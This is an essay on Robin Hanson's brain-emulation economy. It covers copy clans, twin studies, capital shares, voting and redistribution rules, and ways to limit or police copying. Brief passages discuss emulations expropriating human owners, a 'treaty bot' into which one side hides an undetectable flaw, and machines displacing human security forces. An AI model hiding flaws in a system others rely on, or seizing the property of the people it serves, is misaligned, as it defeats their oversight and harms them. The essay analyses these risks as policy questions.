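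The 2020 survey, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran, reversed the earlier result, with about 40 percent favouring death and 35 percent survival. It also asked about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, which is closer to Hanson's scenario. Just over half thought the person would die, and a little over a quarter thought she would survive.

The teletransporter is also an easier case than a superorganism. The traveller who steps out remembers everything up to the moment she stepped in. When a group deletes an em after an hour's work, nobody remembers that hour, because the surviving copies split from her before it began. Someone could be happy to use the teletransporter and still object to being deleted this way.

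However, a clan needs only one founder. Even if just one person in 1,000 had the right attitude, the gains from Shulman's method could far outweigh the talent lost by choosing only from those people. The founders don't have to agree with Parfit, either. Shulman pointed out that a soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Because it is easy to say yes to a survey or a recruiter, an investor would want to see what several copies did when their hour ended.

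### What twins can tell us

Identical twins are the closest thing we have to copies, though they share genes but not memories. The evidence on their personalities contradicts Hanson's remark that twins who live together differ more than those raised apart.

A Minnesota study covered 137 pairs of twins raised apart, 81 of them identical. *Twins Reared Together and Apart* (Segal, 2017), by a psychologist who worked on the study, reports that the median correlation between identical twins over 11 personality scales was 0.49 for those raised apart and 0.51 for those raised together, so living together made almost no difference. But identical twins can still disagree a good deal, since at a correlation of 0.5 the typical gap between their scores is about 70 percent of the gap between two strangers' scores.

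Loyalties can diverge further than temperament. Segal describes Jack and Oskar, identical twins separated at six months. Jack grew up Jewish in Trinidad, while Oskar grew up Catholic in Nazi Germany and joined the Hitler Youth. The researchers found them similar in abilities and personality, yet when the twins first met, at 20, they disagreed about politics and history and parted with no plan to meet again. Both later realized that if they had switched places, each would have held the opinions he now loathed. Copies of an adult would start with the same opinions, so they would have to drift further to disagree as much, but fast ems would have plenty of time for that.

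Most separated twins got on much better. About 80 percent of the identical twins felt closer or more familiar to each other than best friends, compared with about 60 percent of the fraternal twins. Only 20 to 30 percent felt that way about the unrelated siblings they had grown up with. Copies who had never met might therefore take to each other quickly.

Experiments on cooperation have had more mixed results. In *Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999), 59 identical and 37 fraternal twin pairs, aged 10 to 82, played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both compete. Identical twins cooperated more often and kept it up more consistently. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* tested how well 53 identical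 pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of unrelated children of the same age who were raised as siblings could match each other's answers without discussion. The identical twins matched most.

Studies of young children give less support to the idea that identical twins cooperate more. In *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018), researchers watched 139 identical and 302 fraternal pairs, all six and a half years old, work for themselves and then for their twin. Identical twins did not work significantly harder for each other than fraternal twins did. In *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity* (1998), Loh and Elliott gave 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs in Singapore a task in which they pulled marbles from an apparatus. When the twins had to take turns being rewarded, the fraternal pairs competed more, as expected.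 But when every success rewarded both children, the identical twins were markedly more competitive and fought over who got which end of the apparatus.

Loh and Elliott suggested that neither twin in an identical pair was securely in charge. Two copies of a lawyer could have the same problem, because neither is older, wiser or better qualified. A clan might need an arbitrary rule to decide who leads, such as the order in which its members were copied.

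The closest evidence on self-sacrifice comes from a telephone survey of 1,443 adult twins in Spain, *Altruistic Behavior among Twins* (Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues, 2017). On a scale from 0 to 10 for whether they would give their life to save their twin's, identical twins averaged 7.91 and same-sex fraternal twins 7.44, a statistically significant but small difference. If you picked one twin at random from each group, the identical twin would give the higher rating only about 55 percent of the time. The difference between women and men was more than twice as large, and identical twins were no more willing than fraternal twins to hit someone who threatened or insulted their twin.

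So likeness seems to help people cooperate, but it falls far short of making them a superorganism. However, the founders of large clans would be chosen for getting along with their copies, unlike the twins in these studies. Hanson advised anyone who hoped to be copied widely to ask whether they could get along with people like themselves. An investor could test this by making a few copies and having them share an office.

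How much loyalty a clan needs depends on what it is trying to do. If 1 percent of a million copies defect, the other 990,000 can still insure one another, borrow together or support the same politician almost as well. Keeping the price of their work high is much harder, because any one of the 10,000 defectors could be enough to bring the price down.

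## Whether the most copied clans would hold the wealth and power

A clan that can't keep its price up has little left after paying for hardware, however many jobs it fills. Its shares of the em population, wages, capital and political control can differ widely. Suppose copies of the contract lawyer make up half of all ems. If they run at half the speed of everyone else, they do a third of the work and earn about a third of the wages. How much they own and whether they have any say over the laws depend on other things.

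### An economy with one enormous clan

Suppose an em economy has capital worth 100, including the computers that ems run on, and humans own all of it. Its firms produce 100 a month, of which 80 goes to wages and 20 to the owners of factories and land. The ems then pay 72 of their 80 to rent hardware. If the lawyer's clan is half the population and runs at the same speed as everyone else, it earns 40, pays 36 in rent and has 4 left. The clan earns half the wages but has only 4 percent of the income that anyone is free to spend or save, and it owns no capital.

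Now suppose everyone saves everything. Capital doubles every month, as Hanson expects, and the number of ems doubles with it. The clan's savings earn 92 percent a month, the same as everyone else's. The clan owns 19 percent of all capital after one year and 31 percent after two. Its share would eventually approach half, but Hanson expects the em era to end long before that.

The table shows how the result after two years changes with the assumptions about saving, debt and ownership. Other ems own whatever the clan and the humans don't.

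| Change to the example | Clan's share of capital | Humans' share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 38% |
| The clan spends its surplus on leisure | 0% | 61% |
| Rent takes 99 percent of wages instead of 90 | 5% | 91% |
| Human lenders take nine tenths of every em's surplus | 3% | 94% |
| The clan earns only 80 percent a month on its savings, and humans get the difference | 18% | 50% |
| The clan starts with a tenth of all capital | 35% | 34% |
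| Humans spend a tenth of their investment income | 39% | 22% |

How much a clan can save depends heavily on its rent and debt. It can also save less as wages approach subsistence, so the competition that makes the lawyer's copies so numerous also keeps them from owning much. If investors owned the copies outright, the clan would have no surplus. Hanson's claim about wages is therefore a reason to doubt that the largest clans would also be the richest, unless their founders bargained for a stake at the start or the humans spent too much.

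### Patience against numbers

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reach a similar conclusion about an economy in which machines can do all the work. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. They compare this to oasis owners digging so many wells that the price of water falls and the owners earn less than before, even with far more water to sell.

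Once machines no longer need workers, extra machines keep their value and nearly all income goes to whoever owns them. Trammell and Patel expect almost all wealth to end up with people who start out rich, save the most, invest for long-run growth and bind their heirs to do the same. They say it will not go to people with high birthrates, and a copy clan is an extreme case of a high birthrate.

The two scenarios differ because ems are workers, but in both, factories can make substitutes for human labour. Trammell and Patel also favour investors who roughly maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, close to the attitude to risk that Hanson expected selection to produce in ems. A large clan might therefore invest very well but still own little because it started with nothing.

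Most humans would start with little too. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Private firms have grown from 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent, and small investors can rarely buy into them. If the first em companies were private, the typical human would own no shares in them, and neither would the scanned lawyer unless she had asked for shares in return for her scan.

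Critics responded within days. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht discussed two of the essay's claims, that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that people in such debates often leave key assumptions unstated, and that some of those assumptions are false.

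A reader who replied to Trammell and Patel questioned one such assumption, that human owners will keep what they have. Citing Beren Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the reader argued that rapid change creates new kinds of capital and that AIs will understand these sooner than human investors, so the human share will fall to roughly zero.

The same could happen with ems, because human owners would find fast managers as hard to supervise as fast workers. In the example economy, if em managers kept enough of the profits to cut humans' monthly return from 92 percent to 80, humans would own 8 percent of capital after two years instead of 38. That is a small difference in monthly returns given how much the owners would have to trust their managers, and I find it more worrying for them than overspending.

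Trammell and Patel allow one exception to their rule about birthrates. If governments capped the ratio between the highest income and the median, the most fertile could come to hold most of the wealth, because nobody could get far ahead by saving. Redistribution between individuals might similarly favor a large clan.

### Poor ems in rich clans

In *Em Redistribution*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks what kinds of inequality ems would try to reduce. He points out that people today worry mostly about differences in average individual income between families in the same country. They do much less about differences between countries or generations, and they leave parents to deal with differences between siblings. If ems behave similarly, each clan will handle inequality among its own members, and a city will redistribute only between clans that differ in average income per member.

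There would be little redistribution between individual ems, because nearly all of them would earn close to subsistence. Clans would differ enormously in size, resources and respect, but Hanson sees almost no precedent for redistributing to reduce such differences. Governments almost never take from families with many descendants to give to families with few, and they take little from big cities or firms to give to small ones.

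The precedent seems weak to me. No family has ever made up half the population of a modern country, so governments have had no reason to develop a policy about it. They do restrain firms that dominate a market, even if they don't hand the proceeds to smaller rivals. One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias asked whether a clan is more like a person or a family. The answer matters for taxes and aid, because a clan might be the richest taxpayer in the city if it is taxed as one person, but would qualify for a great deal of aid if the city treats it as a million poor relatives.

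Hanson expects that aid to come from humans, since the typical em would have less money than the poorest human. He also notices that taxing rich individuals to help poor ones would, oddly, tend to move money from the descendants of less successful humans to the descendants of more successful ones. Suppose one woman has a million copies who each earn $2.20 an hour, while her neighbour paid for three copies and gave each of them an income of $50 an hour. The tax would take money from the three and give it to the million, although the million's total income is nearly 15,000 times as large.

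In the example economy, a 10 percent tax on the humans' income of 92, divided equally among all ems, would give the lawyer's clan 4.6 a month. The largest clan could therefore gain more from redistribution that ignored clans than the 4 it had left from its wages.

The money might not make any individual em richer, though, because a stipend also pays for more copies. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) discusses a universal basic income that treats digital minds and humans equally. If the digital minds reproduce quickly, the payment has to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead gives money to whoever benefits most from it, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind before it funds a day for a human.

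A post written for Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that equal treatment need not mean equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people call that unfair, so a state could pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive. Hanson thought such a correction might instead lead the state to encourage or even require poor humans to become ems. Higher payments for humans also wouldn't limit the number of ems who claim the lower rate.

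How much em cities would redistribute is hard to predict. Hanson reports that over the last two centuries, big increases in top tax rates mostly followed wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served. The top American rate, for example, rose from 15 to 67 percent in 1917. Wealth, democracy and the ruling party's ideology didn't seem to matter once he allowed for war. He takes this as weak evidence that em cities would redistribute more if they fought large, expensive wars.

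### Humans as retirees

Hanson hopes humans will become the retirees of the em world. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, he points out that humans start out owning everything the em economy grows from, so they could keep much of the land, shares, bonds and patents. We don't kill today's retirees and take their savings, partly because we have ties to them and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems we all depend on. Ems retire too, so they might hesitate to set a precedent for treating retirees this way.

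Caplan objected to Hanson calling these humans marginal. He wrote that if subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of the world's assets today, we would call them fabulously rich and ultimately in charge, even if none of them ran a company. He later asked whether anyone should feel bad for GM's majority shareholders because they don't personally assemble cars. Hanson replied that he had used "marginal" because audiences kept complaining that humans would no longer be at the centre of things. He agreed that humans could own most of the em world "for a while" and direct how it spent its spare resources. But he also pointed out, in a comment on Econlib, that shareholders have little control over public companies today.

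Caplan had earlier summed up the scenario as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who argued that population growth need not make people poorer. ThinkProgress, in *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*, answered that the real division was between capital and labour. That is more accurate, because an em with savings could retire in comfort, while a human without savings could not live on an em's wage. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, according to Trammell and Patel, so many humans would reach the em era with nothing to retire on.

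Caplan's other objection is that even rich humans would not stay rich for long, because so many generations of ems would pass in a calendar year. If each generation has only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, he calculated, the chance that it happens within a year is around 40 percent. His figure implies about 100 generations a year:

1 − 0.995^100 = 0.39

The same reasoning gives 63 percent over a two-year era. Caplan meant this as a consequence of Hanson's own scenario. He did not expect it to happen, because he thought employers would choose docile ems.

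The result depends heavily on how long a generation lasts. For kilo-ems, each of those 100 generations would last only ten years. If a generation lasted 25 years, there would be 40 generations, and the risk would be 18 percent a year. If it lasted as long as an 83-year em career, there would be 12, and the risk would be 6 percent a year.

On the other hand, Caplan's 0.5 percent is generous to Hanson. At ten years to a generation, it amounts to one expropriation in 2,000 years, and few systems of property have lasted that long. If expropriations happened at random about once every 500 years of em history, humans would have only a 14 percent chance of going a calendar year without one. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) likewise argues that if wars and revolutions continue at their historical rate but on digital timescales, a human would have to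 survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime.

The calculation also assumes that each generation's risk is independent. Suppose instead there is a 95 percent chance that em institutions are safe, and a 5 percent chance that they are so fragile that each generation has a one in ten chance of seizing human property. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 percent, but the risk over 100 generations is only 5 percent, because institutions that survive a few dozen generations are almost certainly safe.

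Hanson's argument about retirees gives some reason to expect this pattern, since each generation of ems would rely in its own old age on the same laws that protected humans. But the risk could also grow. Ems who remember having human friends will retire, and one of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias noted that humans would be unusually easy to identify and act against as a group. If the risk started at 0.5 percent per generation and rose by a fiftieth each generation, the total risk over 100 generations would be 79 percent.

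Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" rather than told readers not to worry, and that he could say little about what came after the em era. Caplan replied that his calculation put the danger within the first year, and asked what was wrong with it. Its weak point is the assumption that the generations are independent, but correcting that could raise or lower the estimate. So neither Caplan's calculation nor Hanson's analogy with pensions shows whether humans would probably lose everything within a year.

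### Extinct, or merely outnumbered

Bostrom distinguishes two ways one group can outcompete another. The losing group may gradually lose its resources until it dies out, as usually happens in nature. Or it may survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

In his chapter summaries, Hanson predicts that humans' share of wealth will fall while their total wealth rises fast. In the example economy, if humans spend a tenth of their investment income, their share of capital falls from 100 to 22 percent in two years, but their capital grows nearly two-million-fold. An em clan that loses its trade and has no savings is worse off, since it can't pay for its hardware and disappears unless somebody keeps it running or stores a copy.

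Bostrom considers even a peaceful decline a disaster if the winners are minds without consciousness or joy, because those minds would use up resources that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that the losers could protect their property forever, and warns that the winners could take it by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour, without using force.

A shrinking share need not be bad for humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might find owning 0.01 percent of a vastly richer world at least 90 percent as good as owning all of it. Arb Research complains that they don't explain the figure, and guesses they mean that extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already rich.

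The result depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer. After two years in which the economy doubles every month, owning 0.01 percent of it would make humans about 1,700 times as rich as they were at the start. If each tenfold increase in wealth is worth the same amount to them, that gives them a little under half the benefit of owning everything. For the same share to give them 90 percent of the benefit on this assumption, the economy would have to grow by a factor of about 10^40. Shulman and Bostrom are thinking of astronomical wealth, and their figure is much harder to defend for Hanson's short era.

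### Who gets a vote

If every em has a vote, the lawyer's clan in the example economy has half the votes but owns little or nothing. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would let a majority control transfer payments and the system of property rights. The clan could then use its votes to gain the capital it had not saved.

Copying also makes elections cheap to buy. Suppose a candidate in a city of ten million is 100,000 votes behind and has a willing supporter to copy. If hardware costs $2 an hour each, running 100,000 copies for an hour costs $200,000. Running them at a hundredth of human speed cuts the cost to $2,000 and still gives each copy 36 seconds of subjective time to vote. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation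 of minds.

Hanson also writes in his chapter summaries that one vote per em works badly. He thinks it would be feasible to weight votes by speed, so that an em who runs a thousand times faster than a human has a thousand times the votes of an em at human speed. A clan would then gain no votes by splitting one fast em into many slower ones. Weighting by speed is also arguably fairer because, as a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Ideas wanted* pointed out, a four-year term lasts 40 years for an em who runs at ten times human speed.

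Another commenter replied that if ems can buy speed, this rule roughly means more power for the rich. It would give votes to whoever can afford to run ems, but they wouldn't have to own hardware. The lawyer's clan owns none and would still have half the votes, because it rents half the hardware. The city would also have to measure speed over a long period. If it counted only the hour of the election, the candidate could still buy her 100,000 votes for $200,000. Averaging speed over a month would raise the price to about $146 million. Hanson accepts that such a system needs intrusive monitoring, because officials would have to know which ems were running and how fast.

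Another solution is to make copies share a vote. One participant in *Ideas wanted* suggested that an em split her voting power with each copy she makes, so that the total stays the same and politics shifts only when somebody changes her mind. Shulman and Bostrom mention a similar rule, and argue that humans would probably accept one if they could duplicate themselves. Roger Dearnaley, in his dialogue with Herd, *After Alignment*, proposes one vote per original human, however many uploads they have. He argues in *3. Uploading* that uploads would not automatically share our interests, or one another's, because humans don't either.

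Sharing votes removes the reward for copying, but it leaves most of the population with almost no say. If a thousand clans do nearly all the work and eight billion humans keep their votes, the ems have about one vote in eight million. A clan of a billion copies, who have lived separate lives and may disagree about everything, would have to agree on a single ballot or divide it into billionths. A third suggestion in the discussion was to give copies full votes after a delay, once they have diverged from the original, much as children wait 18 years. But a kilo-em lives through 18 years in less than a week, so a clan could still gain votes by making copies a week before the election.

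Somebody would have to enforce any of these rules, and in an em city the police, soldiers and officials would mostly be ems. The reader who criticised Trammell and Patel argued that humans control states partly because states depend on human minds and human security forces, and that this control would weaken as machines took over those jobs. Owning the hardware would give humans some leverage, but only while the ems guarding it followed orders.

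Political control might not go to the largest clan either. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of many firms and cities. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible than today, because a ruler could run faster than her subjects and put short-lived copies of herself in the posts that require the most trust. A clan with a few thousand members in key offices could govern a city even if the lawyer's copies did half the work there.

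## Whether law or agreement could limit copying

Besides setting rules about votes and taxes for the copies that exist, a government could limit how many are made. Hanson argued about this with James Hughes, a bioethicist who had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Hanson came across the passage in 2006 and objected on a mailing list. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published their emails, with a closing statement from each, as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007).

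Hanson objected that he had predicted low wages without celebrating them, and that he had said nothing about a ruling elite. He took light regulation only as a starting point. Hughes wanted a basic income, redistribution from rich to poor, and strong regulation to slow the transition if the economy began doubling every few weeks.

Hanson replied that the only way to keep wages far above the cost of making an upload is to prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing. To stop selection as well, the law would have to severely limit how many copies anyone could have. Hughes accepted that labour laws would mean fewer uploads. He compared them to laws that send children to school instead of work, which give parents less reason to have large families.

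One of Hughes's ideas was to require ems to spend at least 30 percent of their processing time on themselves. If hardware costs $2 an hour, that raises the cost of an hour's work to $2.86. Wages would rise by 43 percent, but an em would spend the whole increase on running herself in her free time, so she would still live at subsistence, though with much more leisure.

### Who are the poor?

Hanson also asked whom Hughes wanted to help. People in this world are human or em, rich or poor, and copied a little or a lot, which makes eight classes. The contract lawyer's copies are poor individually but rich as a clan, while a human may have several times an em's income and still go hungry. It is unclear how much help that human should get if she could become an em but refuses. The poorest may be the ems that a law prevents from existing.

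Hughes first said that redistribution from "rich to poor" would be enough, however many people there were and whatever form they took. He later called clans a really serious problem and suggested a legislature with two houses, one representing personalities and the other bodies. Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people, because they diverge quickly. Both thought that humans who refused to upload would have a weaker claim to extra help.

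Hanson and Hughes disagreed more deeply about ems that are never created. Hanson thought that creating a life worth living is good, so preventing vast numbers of such lives is a serious, though not necessarily decisive, objection to high wages. Hughes answered that only existing people have rights. If he is right, a strict limit on copying would reduce the world's output somewhat but would not wrong the ems it kept from being created.

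In his closing statement, Hanson complained that Hughes had treated his silence about regulation as opposition to it. He added that the scenario should trouble conservatives too, since it might contain far more men than women and almost no children.

### What each rule would do

The table uses the earlier example, in which human workers earned $100 an hour, an em costs $2 an hour to run, and the elasticity of demand for labour is 1.5. With that elasticity, output is proportional to total pay. Workers and output are shown relative to their levels under free copying, which are set at 100.

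| Rule | Hourly wage | Workers | Output | Clans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying | $2 | 100 | 100 | A few large ones |
| Ban on copying | $100 | 0.3 | 14 | None |
| Quota on the total number of ems | $20 | 3 | 32 | Depends on who gets permits |
| At most 1,000 copies of anyone | $2 to $4.20 | 65 | 69 | Millions |
| Tax of $2 an hour on each em | $4, half of it tax | 35 | 71 | A few large ones |

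The quota keeps wages at ten times the free-market level, which is about the most Hanson thought regulation could achieve. It does this by preventing 97 percent of the ems that would otherwise exist, and it reduces output by two thirds.

A cap on copies per person has little effect on wages, because employers can scan more people. Suppose free copying would produce ten billion ems, all as able as the best of ten billion humans. With a cap of 1,000, employers would need about 6.5 million originals. On Hanson's assumptions about talent, the least able of these would do a bit less than half as much work an hour as the best. She would earn $2 because plenty of others could replace her, while the best would earn about $4.20 because the cap would prevent further copies of her. Output would fall less if different people were best at different jobs. Even with this cap, employers could pick just one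 person in 1,500, so Hanson was right that only a severe cap would end selection.

In 1994 Hanson preferred a tax on uploads and copies to a ban, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out. In the example, the tax brings in $250 an hour for every job that existed before ems, two and a half times what the job used to pay, so the government could compensate every displaced worker and have money left over. Each em would still live on $2 an hour, and Hanson noted that if you count each copy separately, the tax takes from the poor to pay the relatively rich. The science fiction writer David Brin, commenting on the debate, thought a tax on rapid copying might make the poorest uploads poorer but encourage families to invest more in each copy.

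A tax can also change which values win. Without one, Carol gets the legal work at $1.91 a contract, while Bill, who is faster but wants a dollar an hour for himself, has to charge $2.31. A tax of $4 an hour raises Carol's price to $5.55 and Bill's to $5.38. Bill then gets the work, because his spending money is now a small part of what an hour of his work costs.

Breaking up the largest clans would be cheap by comparison. The best clan in a trade can undercut the second best by only about 3 percent, so a surcharge of seven cents an hour would cancel its lead. Spreading the work over the hundred best people would take a surcharge of about 40 cents on the very best and smaller ones on those ranked just below. A government worried mainly about a few clans dominating the population could therefore limit their dominance without giving up most of the new wealth.

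### Permits and endowments

Shulman and Bostrom propose limits on copying digital minds. They ask what we would do if people could pour garden waste into a machine and have a baby every few minutes. They think societies would probably limit how fast people could reproduce, because otherwise some would have enormous numbers of children they couldn't support. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs, or the government might issue a fixed number of permits. They argue that if we would accept such limits for ourselves, it may be fair to apply similar ones to digital minds.

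The effect of a bond depends on who can get the money back. In an economy that doubles every month, an endowment of about $2,100 would earn enough to run an em at human speed indefinitely. If the law required each new copy to have that much but let her borrow it, she would pay for her hardware with the income from the endowment and pay the interest on the loan with her wage of $2 an hour. Wages, output and clan sizes would hardly change, though she could keep running if her job disappeared.

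If the law instead requires a gift that nobody can recover, investors have no reason to pay for copies. Only ems who have savings and want company will make them. Wages rise and output falls, by an amount that depends on how generous the rich clans are. The lawyer's clan, which has almost no savings, stops growing.

In their later *Propositions* (revised 2023, published 2025), Bostrom and Shulman add a reason to regulate copying that is unrelated to wages. They argue that companies and states may lack a parent's sympathy for the minds they create, so the law should prevent them from creating minds whose lives won't be good enough. They suggest that the law might also limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive for making them.

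A forum reply, *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, called the list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, comparing it to an attempt to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that the Declaration's categories no longer fit. This criticism applies less to ems than to other digital minds, because ems have human minds. But the Declaration gives every adult the right to found a family, and it is hard to see how that right could remain unlimited if copying were cheap.

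### Why a guaranteed income runs out

Unlike a bond, a basic income would subsidize copying. If the state pays for an em's hardware, she can take a job at any wage above zero, so falling wages no longer give her a reason to stop copying herself.

Bostrom argued that a government that guaranteed ems an income and let them copy themselves without limit would quickly go bankrupt, even if the economy grew extremely fast. Suppose the government starts with 100 times as much revenue as it needs, the economy doubles every month, and the number of ems doubles every week. Each month the number of claimants grows about twentyfold and revenue only twofold, so the money runs short after about two months. If factories can't build processors that quickly, ems will bid up the rent on existing processors until the guaranteed income no longer covers it.

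Settling space would only postpone the problem. Bostrom pointed out in a footnote that even if we expanded in all directions at the speed of light, our resources would grow only as a power of time, while an unlimited population can grow exponentially. Between years 100 and 200 of such an expansion, the volume within reach would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled only once a year would grow by a factor of about 10^30.

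Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run as well as the very long run. One such rule would pay a single income per original and make her copies share it. That would protect the budget, but the members of the largest clans would get almost nothing.

### Hidden copies

Any limit on copying that raises wages also gives people a reason to break it. Hanson imagined an upload called John Smith who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. An upload costs $1 a year to run, but the law requires a wage of $100 a year. Hiring workers legally would cost Smith $1 million a year. Running 10,000 secret copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies wouldn't report him. If inspectors caught one such business in ten each year, the fine would have to exceed $9.9 million to make cheating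 unprofitable.

Hanson thought that to stop uploads from copying themselves, a government might have to inspect every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or estimate how many workers it took to make each product. It would also have to prevent any country from becoming a "free wage zone", which would require global governance. Hughes agreed.

They disagreed about how bad the enforcement would be. Hughes compared it to enforcing speed limits. He said he sped to work every day but had gotten only two tickets in ten years. Hiring enough police to catch all speeding drivers would cost too much, but trackers in cars could catch them cheaply, and voters could then decide whether they wanted the law enforced. He expected technology to make surveillance of computers cheaper too.

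In the summaries of his later book, Hanson still says that limiting copying would take strong global surveillance, which is hard to manage. But he also describes how police could make surveillance less intrusive by sending short-lived copies to study private information and report only the crimes they found. Bostrom and Shulman similarly propose inspectors who discard their memories after reporting and whose software anyone can check. They think society will need to see inside private computers anyway, because otherwise an owner could secretly imprison or torture the minds there. But they warn that better cryptography may make some things easier to hide.

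### Could one country do it alone?

In his closing statement, Hughes recommended Bostrom's essay on human evolution as a more careful response to Hanson than his own. Bostrom argues there that only a singleton could control selection. By this he means a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Competition may favour minds without the qualities we value, such as consciousness or a capacity for play.
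2. Nobody can stop such minds from appearing. Minds change in unpredictable ways as they learn and combine, and some people alive today would already copy themselves freely and give up all leisure.
3. Somebody therefore has to change which minds multiply, for example by taxing some and subsidising others.
4. Markets won't do this on their own. The stronger minds may steal from the others, values may drift, and people who want to preserve a way of life may leave the cost to their neighbours.
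5. A country that does it alone becomes less productive, so its rivals outgrow it, or it foresees this and gives up the policy.
6. So only a power without rivals can keep the policy going.

A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a very powerful machine, or a moral code that everyone enforces. Hughes doubted that these options would appeal to voters. He thought most people would not want to live under a despot or a machine, and would not trust a moral code to restrain cheats.

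The fifth step matters most, and it can happen very fast. Suppose strict limits cover 99 percent of the world economy and slow its growth to one doubling every two months, while the remaining 1 percent doubles every month. The unregulated part would be larger within 14 months and would make up about 98 percent of the total after two years. Shulman similarly argues that the country with the fewest rules could soon have most of the world's economic and military power, and that others might drop their own rules to keep up.

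But the result depends on how much the limits slow growth. If they slowed it by only 1 percent a month, the regulated countries would still have nearly 99 percent of the economy after two years. A surcharge on large clans might have an effect that small, but a quota that raised wages tenfold would almost certainly slow growth more. The regulated countries would also have about a year to put pressure on their rival while it was still small. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent policy that slows growth a lot than against one that slows it slightly and is meant to last only through Hanson's short era.

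### Inspectors copied from both sides

Countries that distrust each other might still agree to limit copying if each could check on the other. Shulman imagined two governments, each with officials copied from a different em. Both would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would go everywhere and test everyone. The teams would run inside software that both sides could examine, so that neither could tamper with them. Any member could raise the alarm alone. Messages home would be short and public, to prevent secret codes. The inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so that they remembered no military secrets their own side could use.

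The inspectors would not have to cost much. If each cost $2 an hour, watching every em for one hour in a hundred would add only two cents to the hourly cost of a worker. Shulman thought there might be as many inspectors as other residents, which at the same rate would double the cost of every worker and reduce output as much as the tax in the table.

Bostrom and Shulman found a weakness in a related idea, the "treaty bot", an AI that two rivals build to enforce their agreement. If both help to build it, the more skilled side may hide a flaw that the other can't find. It would be safer for the less skilled side to design the bot and the other to inspect it, but the less skilled side may not be able to build one good enough. Using copied ems as inspectors avoids part of this problem because each side sends someone it already trusts, though both sides still have to trust the computers those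 inspectors run on.

The greater danger is that the system works too well. Shulman warned that governments staffed in this way could enforce a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Dictators today depend on officials who may lose faith in the regime, but fresh copies would not have time to lose it. Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton might make oppression global and permanent. That is a strong reason to limit inspectors to counting copies and reporting the number, though someone would have to stop a government from widening the inspectors' orders later.

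### Would it help to wait?

Governments could also delay the first ems, but Hanson argued in 1994 that this would make the transition more sudden and more unequal. A ban in one country would only move the work to another, and even a world government might miss people who copied themselves in secret. Meanwhile computers would keep improving, which would increase the first ems' head start over later ones. Hanson also thought a sudden change was more likely to cause military and social instability.

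A temporary ban on ems could make wages fall much faster once it was lifted. Suppose ems can be run today for $64 an hour, and the cost of hardware halves every two years. Without a ban, the wage would fall from $64 to $2 over ten years. If governments ban ems for those ten years and then lift the ban, the wage can fall from $100 to $2 as fast as factories can make the hardware.

Hughes thought a rapid transition was dangerous and undemocratic, and that governments should slow it down if it began. Hanson's argument does not rule this out, because it applies to postponing the first em while computers improve. A government could allow ems but limit their number with permits, then raise the limit gradually. In the example, if there were initially as many permits as human workers, and the number of permits grew by 80 percent a year, it would reach the level of free copying after about ten years.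 People would have time to buy shares and write laws, and the early clans would have less of a head start if the permits went to many different originals. But the plan would need the same worldwide enforcement as any other limit, and the temptation to cheat would grow as hardware became cheaper.

Shulman suggested that we might do best to select, test and cultivate the first ems carefully, in the hope that they would be benevolent. They might later set up a singleton themselves, and he worried that competition could by then have left them with values quite alien to humans.

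## What is left of the argument if other AI comes first

Nobody would need to limit the copying of ems if employers had something cheaper to copy. Hanson assumes in the summary of his book that other AI will be "less than halfway to human level abilities" when ems arrive.

AI researchers had told Hanson that progress was slow, and in a talk about the book he adds that they had noticed no acceleration. They reported covering 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability every 20 years. Hanson expected ems within about a century. At the reported pace, other AI would cover another 25 to 50 percent of the distance in that time, which would explain "less than halfway".

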